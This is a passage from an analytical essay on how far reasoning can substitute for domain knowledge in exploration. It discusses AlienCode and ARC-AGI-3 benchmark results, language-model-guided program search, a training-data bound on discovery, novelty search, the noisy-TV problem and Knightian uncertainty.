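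The best run in AlienCode, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, rose from 3.8% to 89.0%. The designers varied what the systems received to find out where such gains come from. The table gives the median of the ten systems in AlienCode, except in the first row.

| What the system received | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| More turns to think, no feedback | 0.5–11.0% (range) |
| Results of preset, randomly generated experiments | 5.7% |
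| Results of the experiments from its own best run, replayed | 41.2% |
| Results of experiments it chose, average of three runs | 43.0% |
| Results of experiments it chose, best of three runs | 67.4% |
| The complete rules, no experiments | 53.1% |
| The complete rules, after its own best run | about 74% |

Comparing the first two rows shows that feedback from 48 random experiments hardly helped, even though the experiments were valid programs and about as numerous as those a middling system ran for itself. Much of the systems' ability therefore lay in choosing what to test.

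The replay was meant to isolate the effect of choosing experiments. Each system received the same results as in its best run and still recorded its hypotheses along the way, but it no longer decided what to try next. Nine of the ten systems did worse, and the designers attribute the difference to the benefit of directing one's own experiments.

That benefit is probably smaller than the drop from 67.4% to 41.2% suggests. The higher figure is the best of three runs, while each replay was a single run. A best run usually benefits from some luck in interpreting the results, which a replay doesn't preserve. When Tencent's Hy4 preview went through the same experiments three times, it ended at 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%. The systems' average self-directed run scored hardly more than the replays, although the replays had the advantage of using experiments from the best run. Choosing experiments made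 no difference in AlienLogic, where self-directed and replayed exploration scored equally, and replayed experiments beat random ones by a median of 22.1 points.

Giving systems the rules shows whether the difficulty lies in finding them or using them. In AlienLogic, systems that received the rules scored 96–100%, while the best score after exploration was 81.0%. The hard part was finding the rules, and a less able system with them would beat a more able one without them. In AlienCode, using the rules was also hard. Systems that explored before receiving the rules usually did better than those that only received them, by a median of 14.5 points, so their experiments had also given them practice.

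#### How the gains arrived

Scores in AlienCode tended to rise in sudden jumps. Two rules about counting positions in a list affect 51 of the 70 tasks. Systems gained at least 30 points in a single round 13 times, and 12 of those gains came in the round when the system first stated one of these rules correctly.

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed both with a single program. It printed a list, fetched items from several positions and cut out a section, so that every result differed from the one expected from the manual. By the end of that round, the system could state 28 of the 31 rules, up from 8, and its score rose from 11.0% to 81.9%. A random experiment would rarely have combined these tests so usefully.

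Two runs of Kimi K3, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show how much can depend on one missing fact. One run ended at 79.0% and the other at 5.7%, even though Kimi K3 could state 22 of the rules in the lower-scoring run. AlienCode scrambles whole numbers one way in ordinary code and another way inside a function, and 69 of the 70 tasks require the second way. In the lower-scoring run, Kimi K3 stated that rule correctly at the outset but later lost it. It then wrote almost every function with the wrong numbers, so everything else it had learned was worth little.

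Thinking for longer did not guarantee a higher score. Grok 4.6 scored 69.0% in its best run after processing about half a million tokens (short pieces of text), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed nine times as many and scored 12.9%. Because these are different systems, the comparison can't show whether more thinking would have helped either one.

Results also varied widely between runs of the same system, by up to 73.3 points in AlienCode. Repeating the final test changed scores by only a few points, and every run used nearly all of its experiments, so the differences arose during exploration. Six of the 30 runs ended at least three points below an earlier score. A single impressive run is therefore weak evidence that a system can explore reliably.

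A system's performance in one world was also a weak guide to its performance in the other. The correlation between the systems' rankings in the two worlds was 0.35, but with ten systems the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The AlienLogic rankings themselves mean little, since eight of the ten scores lay within about seven points of one another.

The designers stress that both worlds are deterministic and that every experiment gives an exact result. Scientists work with noisy measurements and expensive or irreversible trials, and their projects last far longer than four rounds. They rarely have a fixed list of rules to find. So the experiments show that strong reasoners can learn unfamiliar rules quickly when feedback is excellent.

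### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the foundation ARC Prize, uses small two-dimensional games and removes the instructions as well. The player has to work out what the controls do, how the parts of the game interact and what counts as winning. The games assume only basic priors of the kind Chollet lists, such as the existence of objects. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

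At first, leading systems could hardly play ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

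ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It shows the model the game and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarizes the older part of the record of play when the record gets too long. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

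| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning generally helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with reasoning off and the adapter on than it did at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of that gain presumably comes from how the adapter keeps the record of play.

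OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with both features switched on. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the explanation is plausible.

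ARC Prize defends the plain harness as a fair way to compare companies' models, according to The Decoder. The adapter seems the better test of whether a reasoner can learn an unfamiliar domain, because a human player remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. A reasoner that keeps losing what it has found out remains unfamiliar with the game throughout. Much of what looked like a lack of intelligence in these systems was a failure to accumulate domain understanding.

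Astra also used experience efficiently. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected systems to need far more exploration than people even when they could finish a game, but its researchers found that once a leading system understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra wrote itself short notes on where things were, which controls moved them and what to do next, which resembled a causal model of the game.

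Other companies' systems soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and, on 17 November 2026, 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The same table shows that how well a system solves puzzles from examples is a poor guide to how well it explores. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which supply the examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to find its own evidence.

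These scores don't show that a system can master any new field. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games was public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. Opus 5 only matched two rivals on a private set of puzzle games. A system that has practised on many such games knows something about the genre, even if each new game is unfamiliar. ARC Prize says that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that Astra can learn whatever a person can.

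### Informed proposals and random ones

Program search measures more directly how much prior knowledge helps in proposing changes. A computer repeatedly changes programs and keeps those that perform better. The changes can be random, or a language model trained on a large amount of code can suggest them.

In 2022, Joel Lehman and colleagues compared random mutation with a language model trained on programmers' edits. They took a short program that checks whether a row of four bits contains an odd number of ones, put between one and five bugs in it, and measured how often each method fixed all the bugs with a single change. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it never succeeded. The language model performed well until there were five bugs.

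The arithmetic is the same as for the glaze recipes. If a random change fixes a given bug once in a thousand tries, fixing five at once takes about 10^15 tries. The model needs far fewer because it infers what the program is for and changes several parts together. However, the test favours the model, because random mutation could have fixed the bugs one at a time if each repair had improved the score a little.

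LLM-SR, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues published in 2025, applies the method to Eureqa's task, finding equations in data. A language model proposes the form of an equation as a short program, and a standard method fits its constants. On problems altered so that the model couldn't just reproduce a known formula, LLM-SR found better equations than older evolutionary programs did, using roughly a thousandth as many candidates. The results got worse when the researchers withheld the description of the problem and the meaning of the variables, so part of the advantage came from information about what the numbers stood for.

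Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses the same loop on harder problems. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method known had needed 49 since 1969. In separate tests, results got worse when its designers removed the evolutionary loop, removed the background information from the model's instructions, or used only a smaller language model. Selection, knowledge and ability each contributed, and none fully made up for the loss of another. The designers didn't try replacing the language model with random mutation, so their experiment doesn't show how much the model contributed overall.

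In all these cases the designers supply a score to improve. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that has no set goal and searches a dataset for anything surprising. The system proposes a hypothesis and prompts a language model many times to judge whether it is true, using the answers to estimate a probability. It then writes and runs a statistical test, adds the result to the prompt and repeats the estimate. If the probability crosses 50% in either direction, the hypothesis counts as a surprise. A tree search returns to the lines of enquiry that have produced the most surprises while still trying neglected ones.

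Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 real datasets, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each, using two OpenAI models. GPT-4o answers without lengthy reasoning, while o4-mini was trained to reason at length first. The reasoning model produced "modest, but steady, gains" in the number of surprises, and its hypotheses were more complex. A good search strategy also mattered less with o4-mini. Tree search clearly beat a greedy method that always pursued the most promising line when both used GPT-4o, but the two were level with o4-mini, possibly because that model repeated itself less.

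This is some evidence that extra reasoning helps only a little when knowledge is roughly constant, but it is hard to interpret because each model's score counted the results that were surprising given its own beliefs. A model with more accurate beliefs should find the same data less surprising, so a better reasoner could find more of value and still score lower. The two models also differed in ways other than how long they reasoned.

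For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues wrote a program that searched without a language model. It ran simple prepared tests on up to a million subsets of the data in under ten minutes. After a language model had put the findings into words and removed duplicates, an average of 109 surprises remained. Fast, uninformed search was productive, but it found only the shallow kinds of relationship that the prepared tests covered.

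### Why a language model is not a newcomer

No system so far has combined great reasoning ability with a real lack of prior knowledge, as Cotton-Barratt's naive genius would. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go strategy, but it had no general ability to reason. Today's language models reason well, but they were trained on much of what people have written.

AlienCode was designed so that no system could remember its rules, but a model may still know concepts that make those rules easy to guess. For example, the language scrambles numbers. The command to print 100 prints 127, which looks like adding 27, but the command to print 1 prints 26. A programmer soon suspects XOR, an operation that writes two numbers in binary and marks the places where they differ. Applying XOR with 27 turns 100 into 127 and 1 into 26. Someone who had never met binary numbers could collect the same outputs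 and be baffled for a long time.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence by changing models' training data. It starts from a statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen. If a potter looks at 100 tiles and 20 of them have a glaze that appears on no other tile, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next tile will have a glaze she hasn't seen. If every glaze has appeared many times, she has probably seen nearly all of them. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a fact that appears only once in the training data a monofact.

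They prove that the share of monofacts limits how often a model can make discoveries, meaning true statements that weren't in its training data. If a share m of the training facts are monofacts, and no plausible unseen statement has a probability of being true higher than b, then the expected share of discoveries in the model's output is at most about b × m, plus allowances for chance and for poor calibration (a calibrated model's probabilities match how often things are true). For example, if m is 20% and b is 50%, at most about a tenth of a calibrated model's statements can be expected to be discoveries.

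The proof also ties discovery to error. If each plausible candidate has a one in ten chance of being true, the model will make, on average, nine false claims for every discovery. More data or a test that weeds out false claims could raise those odds, but if the model stated only claims that were certain, it would discover nothing.

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two fairly small models on either materials or DNA. The first task was to name a material from its required properties and a partial description of its crystal structure. The second was to find the single edit that would give a stretch of DNA a specified activity. The answers became public only after the models' original training ended. In the materials task, a monofact was a combination of chemical elements that appeared only once. Both models found more of the right answers as the researchers raised the share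 of monofacts from zero to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same.

Two further experiments address whether ability can replace knowledge. In the first, the researchers varied how long one of the models reasoned before answering. More reasoning raised its success rate, but the model still did worse when its training data contained few monofacts. In the second, they gave the materials task to a model trained only on DNA, and its success rate dropped substantially. A model trained on both fields did slightly better than one trained on materials alone, but only when the DNA data consisted entirely of monofacts.

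The DNA-trained model is an imperfect stand-in for a clever outsider. Its original training included plenty of chemistry, and some of its failures may have come from learning to write DNA edits instead of chemical formulas. The test also accepted only the answer on record, so a different material with the required properties counted as a failure. None of the models could make a material and test it. An outsider who can run experiments may do far better, as the systems in AlienCode did once they could test their guesses.

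## Does the answer change when exploration has no fixed goal?

Almost every program in the last section worked towards a right answer or a score that its designers had chosen. A potter who only wants to find something worthwhile has neither. She can describe each tile she fires, but she has no basis for ranking a matt brown one above a glossy green one, so she doesn't know which recipe to build on. The farmer adjusting his fertiliser and AlphaGo Zero playing itself both relied on such a ranking.

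Even with a goal, a ranking may be a poor guide, because the steps that lead to a result often don't resemble it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, so the way out is to push them together first. A search that scored each attempt by how far apart the fingers were would reject that first step. Computer scientists call such a score deceptive. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that a score for progress towards a goal provides less information the more ambitious the goal is. If so, having no goal is less of a disadvantage on harder problems.

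### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores progress and rewards difference. It repeats four steps:

1. A computer tries out a batch of candidates and describes the behaviour of each with a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. The computer compares each description with those of the other current candidates and with an archive of earlier finds. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from the k most similar descriptions.
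3. Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a set threshold goes into the archive.
4. The most novel candidates become parents, and altered copies of them form the next batch.

Suppose four earlier robots stopped 10, 12, 13 and 40 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 11 metres is 1 metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. A robot that stops at 30 metres is 10 and 17 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is the average, 13.5. The second robot is more likely to become a parent, even if the exit is just behind the wall at 11 metres. The computer checks for the exit only so that it can end the search when a robot gets there.

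Novelty search can avoid trying everything because many different candidates behave alike. Thousands of control programs will leave a robot stuck in the same corner, and all but the first few score low for novelty. The robots' neural networks also start small and grow, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones. For a two-legged robot, the simplest behaviours are ways of falling over. Once the archive contains enough of these, staying upright for a step or two is one of the few new behaviours left. A score for distance might instead favour the robot that falls furthest forward, which is no closer to walking. In Lehman and Stanley's simulation, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those from a search that rewarded walking.

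Their other experiment used two mazes with dead ends near the exit. Each simulated robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the walls and four that showed roughly which way the exit was. The searches differed only in the rule that chose the parents, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Most novel stopping place | Closest to the exit | Random choice |
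|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and the search by distance about 56,000. In the hard maze, the robots that stopped closest to the exit were in a dead end. Their descendants would have had to move away from the exit to make progress, but the scoring rule favoured those that stayed, and it did no better than choosing parents at random. (A later passage in the paper gives four successes for this search instead of three.)

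The result is striking, but the hard maze was designed to be deceptive, and the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a method that performs best on every problem. A closed maze also suits novelty search, because a search that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. Novelty search ignored the exit when it chose parents, but the robots had sensors that showed its direction.

### Who decides what counts as new?

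Novelty search works without a goal but still requires domain knowledge. Lehman and Stanley write that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain". For robots in a maze, they described each robot by where it stopped, because where a robot ends up in a maze matters more than how it travels.

They also tried less suitable arrangements. With two outer walls missing, a robot could score as novel by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly different direction from earlier robots, without learning anything about the maze. In another test, they used the closed hard maze but described each robot only by its distance from the exit, and 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Distance alone doesn't distinguish a robot stuck in a dead end from one equally far from the exit but in the right corridor. If a robot reaches the dead end first, the one in the right corridor gets no credit for novelty.

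The amount of detail in the description mattered less than whether it preserved useful differences between robots. Dividing the maze into 16 squares and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. Recording a robot's position 200 times during its run, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, did not noticeably harm the search.

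Suppose somebody had instead recorded whether the robot was touching a wall at each of 400 moments. There are 2^400 such records, or about 10^120. A robot that kept bumping around the first corridor could produce a new record almost every time, while one that reached an unexplored part of the maze might look no more unusual. The archive would fill up with different ways of bumping into the same walls. The 400 position numbers avoid this problem because entering a new corridor changes many of them by a large amount. Lehman and Stanley didn't test wall touches, and starting with small networks might reduce the problem, since small networks tend to behave in regular ways.

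A clever newcomer would probably choose well in a maze, because everyone knows something about space, but choosing well among glazes is harder. The mathematician might photograph each tile and compare the pictures point by point. But some glazes craze, or develop a network of fine cracks, and no two tiles crack in exactly the same pattern. He would treat every crazed tile as a discovery, whereas the potter would group them all together. He could find his mistake by firing the same recipe twice and seeing two different patterns. So reasoning and tests can replace some of her knowledge here, but he has to suspect the problem and do extra firings to check.

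### The pull of noise

Curious agents can get stuck in a similar way. One common design rewards an agent for encountering things it predicts badly, because a bad prediction usually means there is something to learn. If the agent is exploring a maze that contains a television showing unpredictable static, it may keep watching the screen indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Suppose one dot on the screen is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best guess is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. Suppose also that the error in an unfamiliar corridor starts at 1 and halves with each visit. After three visits it is 0.125, so the agent now gets twice as much reward from watching the screen, and that reward never falls.

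A common remedy is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of prediction error. The reward is then 0.5 for the first improvement in the corridor, 0.25 for the next, and zero for the static. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness excludes static for much the same reason. *Large Discovery Models* likewise gives candidates credit only for uncertainty that more data would reduce, not for randomness that no amount of data can remove.

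These remedies require the agent to tell noise from things it hasn't yet learned to predict. An encrypted message looks like static to anyone without the key. An agent that gives up on whatever it isn't getting better at predicting will avoid the television, but it may also give up on a real pattern it can't represent.

### Change that nobody foresaw

An explorer with no fixed goal usually works for a long time in a world that keeps changing. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that standard machine learning methods are badly suited to these conditions. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. For example, before anyone had thought of the wheel, nobody could have given a probability that someone would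 invent it.

Lehman and colleagues contrast two strategies. In "anticipate-and-train", designers collect the situations they expect, train a system until it handles them well, and then release it. In "diversify-and-filter", which they attribute to evolution, markets and science, many different approaches exist side by side and later events eliminate the ones that fail. They give four reasons why this makes evolution robust:

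- Lineages have to survive over very long periods, which tests them against many kinds of change.
- Evolution keeps producing varied ways of living, each of which is in effect a bet about the future.
- When one species adapts, it confronts others with situations that none of their ancestors met.
- Any part of an organism can change, including the way it learns.

Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, although they had not evolved there. By contrast, Lehman and colleagues doubt that a driving program trained only in the United States could handle British roads on its first try, as human drivers do.

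They trace the weakness to how researchers state the problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards and usually aims to maximise expected reward, with later rewards counting for less, as they did for AIXI at the two levers. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one, so a disaster at that distance hardly affects what the program learns. Evolution does not discount the future this way. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years and still died out. The usual formulation also assumes that the world will stay as it was in training, which encourages a system to cut its safety margins. An airliner that carries exactly enough fuel does slightly better on every ordinary flight and much worse when its destination airport is closed.

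This argument rests on examples rather than an experiment, and the examples are biased in its favour because people notice the species that overrun a lake and not those that die on arrival. Evolution as a whole has also continued partly because individual lineages could fail without ending it, as the trilobites did. An explorer with a single kiln and one lifetime can't risk many failures. Lehman and colleagues accept that most evolutionary programs don't meet their four conditions, because the candidates soon become alike. No one has yet built an artificial world in which evolution keeps producing innovations as it has on Earth.

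### Can a reasoner hedge instead?

A good reasoner could get many of the same benefits without letting anything die out. It can keep several theories in mind, choose a plan that works under most of them, and allow for events it hasn't thought of.

Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the future is roughly as expected and nothing otherwise, while plan B is worth 8 either way. If p is the chance of a surprise, A is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, so B is better whenever p is above 20%. The reasoner doesn't have to describe the surprise to see this.

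The economist Milton Friedman went much further and rejected Knight's distinction, saying that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that this requires a list of the possible events, and that a caveman who had no concept of a computer had no basis for estimating when someone would invent a graphics chip. That is a good objection to Friedman but not to plan B, because the caveman could still have stored extra food.

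But hedging does depend on domain understanding. The reasoner needs to know roughly how often surprises happen in the field and whether the backup plan would survive them. Extra fuel helps if an airport closes but not if a wing cracks. A newcomer could easily misjudge both the frequency of surprises and the strength of the backup, whereas someone who has worked in the field for twenty years has seen what usually goes wrong. Evolution can work without either estimate, but lineages go extinct as a result.

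A reasoner can also notice that its list of theories is incomplete. If all of them gave very low probabilities to what happened, it should probably look for a new one. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning doesn't help find one, because it only moves probability among the theories already on the list. A comment on *Probabilities, Prioritization and Bayesian Mindset* points to infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed. It uses sets of probability distributions and aims to cover learning when the true hypothesis isn't among those considered.

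Lehman and colleagues doubt that reasoning alone will be enough, because people can reason carefully and still ignore the possibility that their assumptions are wrong. This shows that reasoning can fail, but it doesn't show that better reasoning would. They concede that language models have read about unforeseeable events and might handle such events better if told to consider them. They also count science as an example of diversify-and-filter, so a group of reasoners can evidently use that strategy, just as evolution can.

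### Extending what a search can express

Hedging helps a reasoner survive an unforeseen event, but it doesn't produce the idea the reasoner was missing. Three papers from 2026 address that problem, though the evidence in each is narrower than its proposals.

*Large Discovery Models* distinguishes exploration from discovery. In exploration, a searcher tests candidates it can already describe but whose value it doesn't know. In discovery, it brings in candidates it previously couldn't describe or reach. Suppose the best glaze a potter has fired scores 6, the best she can currently describe would score 7, and the best possible would score 10. Firing more glazes of the kinds she knows can recover only 1 of the 4 points she is missing. She needs a new kind of glaze to recover the other 3. The paper's mathematical analysis divides the shortfall in the same way and calls the part that corresponds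 to these 3 points the "discovery gap".

In the paper's system, a language model proposes candidates, and a statistical model uses past results to predict how well each will do and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The system uses both the prediction and its uncertainty to choose what to test. For example, if one candidate has a predicted score of 7, give or take 0.5, and another has 6, give or take 2, a rule that adds the uncertainty to the prediction picks the second, because 6 + 2 is more than 7 + 0.5.

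In designing small molecules, the combination did over 60% better on a joint measure of several goals than either the language model or a standard statistical search alone. In improving a program that trains a small language model, it achieved about 2.4 times the improvement of the language model alone. These results show that broad knowledge and careful use of feedback work well together. They are weaker evidence about open-ended discovery, because every test ran on a computer with a score that people had chosen. The paper's definition excludes cases where nobody can yet state the objective. The system's new candidates also come from a model trained on a lot of human writing, so the results don't show what an uninformed reasoner could add.

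Sometimes an explorer lacks a variable rather than a candidate. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, point out that "a fixed representation cannot express a variable it omits". Suppose the potter's notebook gives the recipe and the highest temperature of each firing but not how fast the kiln cooled. One recipe comes out glossy half the time and matt the other half, because slow cooling lets crystals grow in the glaze. To anyone who has only the notebook, the finish looks random, so an agent designed to ignore random noise would ignore it too. No formula built from the recorded columns will predict the finish, and collecting more rows won't help.

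The mathematician could get past this by reasoning. If the same recipe and temperature give two different results, something else must have varied, and he could start recording whatever he can measure. But a firing has many features to record, from the weather to the tile's position on the shelf, whereas the potter would check the cooling first.

Yang and colleagues propose systems that would handle such cases by revising the question, the variables and the method of testing as evidence comes in. Most of the paper describes how to build, train and evaluate such systems, but it also reports on GALILEO, a drug-discovery system that combines computer reasoning with robotic and manual laboratory work. Over five rounds, GALILEO responded to its measurements by changing which biological targets it pursued, which tests it ran and how it designed its molecules. Yang and colleagues distinguish this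 result in one field from their larger claim that a general system could do the same across fields, which remains a proposal.

Even when the right variables are recorded, scores may not reveal which of them matters. In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a result about programs that search by writing and scoring other programs, and it applies equally well to tiles. Suppose every tile the potter has fired either contained crushed eggshell and cooled slowly, or had neither feature. If the tiles with both are better, the eggshell or the slow cooling could be responsible, and as with the bubbles and crystals in the earlier notebook, more results of the same kind can't show which. Chen and colleagues consider two possible worlds in which different features matter, so the best candidate differs between them. In at least one of those worlds, a searcher who never separates the features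 must fall short of the best candidate, on average, by at least half the gap between it and the next best.

A successful search tends to create this problem as it builds on its best finds. The features those finds share stop varying, so comparing results no longer shows which of those features are useful. Some variety is therefore worth keeping even when the search has a score to maximize.

Chen and colleagues also show what a searcher gains from knowing the right features. If a score is a weighted sum of d known features, the number of tests needed to find a nearly optimal candidate among K grows roughly with d × log K. If the candidates have nothing in common, the number grows with K. For 20 features and a million candidates, this means about 280 tests instead of a million, leaving out constants that depend on the noise and the accuracy required. The smaller figure assumes that somebody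 has already identified the features.

Their system tries to find them by looking for pairs of programs whose scores differ widely for no known reason. A language model suggests an idea that might explain the difference, and the system then adds the idea to new programs or removes it and compares the results. The system reserves a share of its trials for random exploration, and when progress stalls, it encourages ideas that are uncommon among the best programs so far.

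On 11 mathematical tasks, with 200 programs per task, the system beat two rival methods in most settings and used tests up to five times as efficiently. On all 11 tasks, the ideas it found were also better than code length at ranking programs by score, though code length is a weak baseline. These experiments support the practical value of looking for shared ideas, but they don't establish that each idea the system found causes high scores, because an idea can predict a high score without causing it. People also supplied the scoring method for every task, so the system never had to decide what was worth finding.
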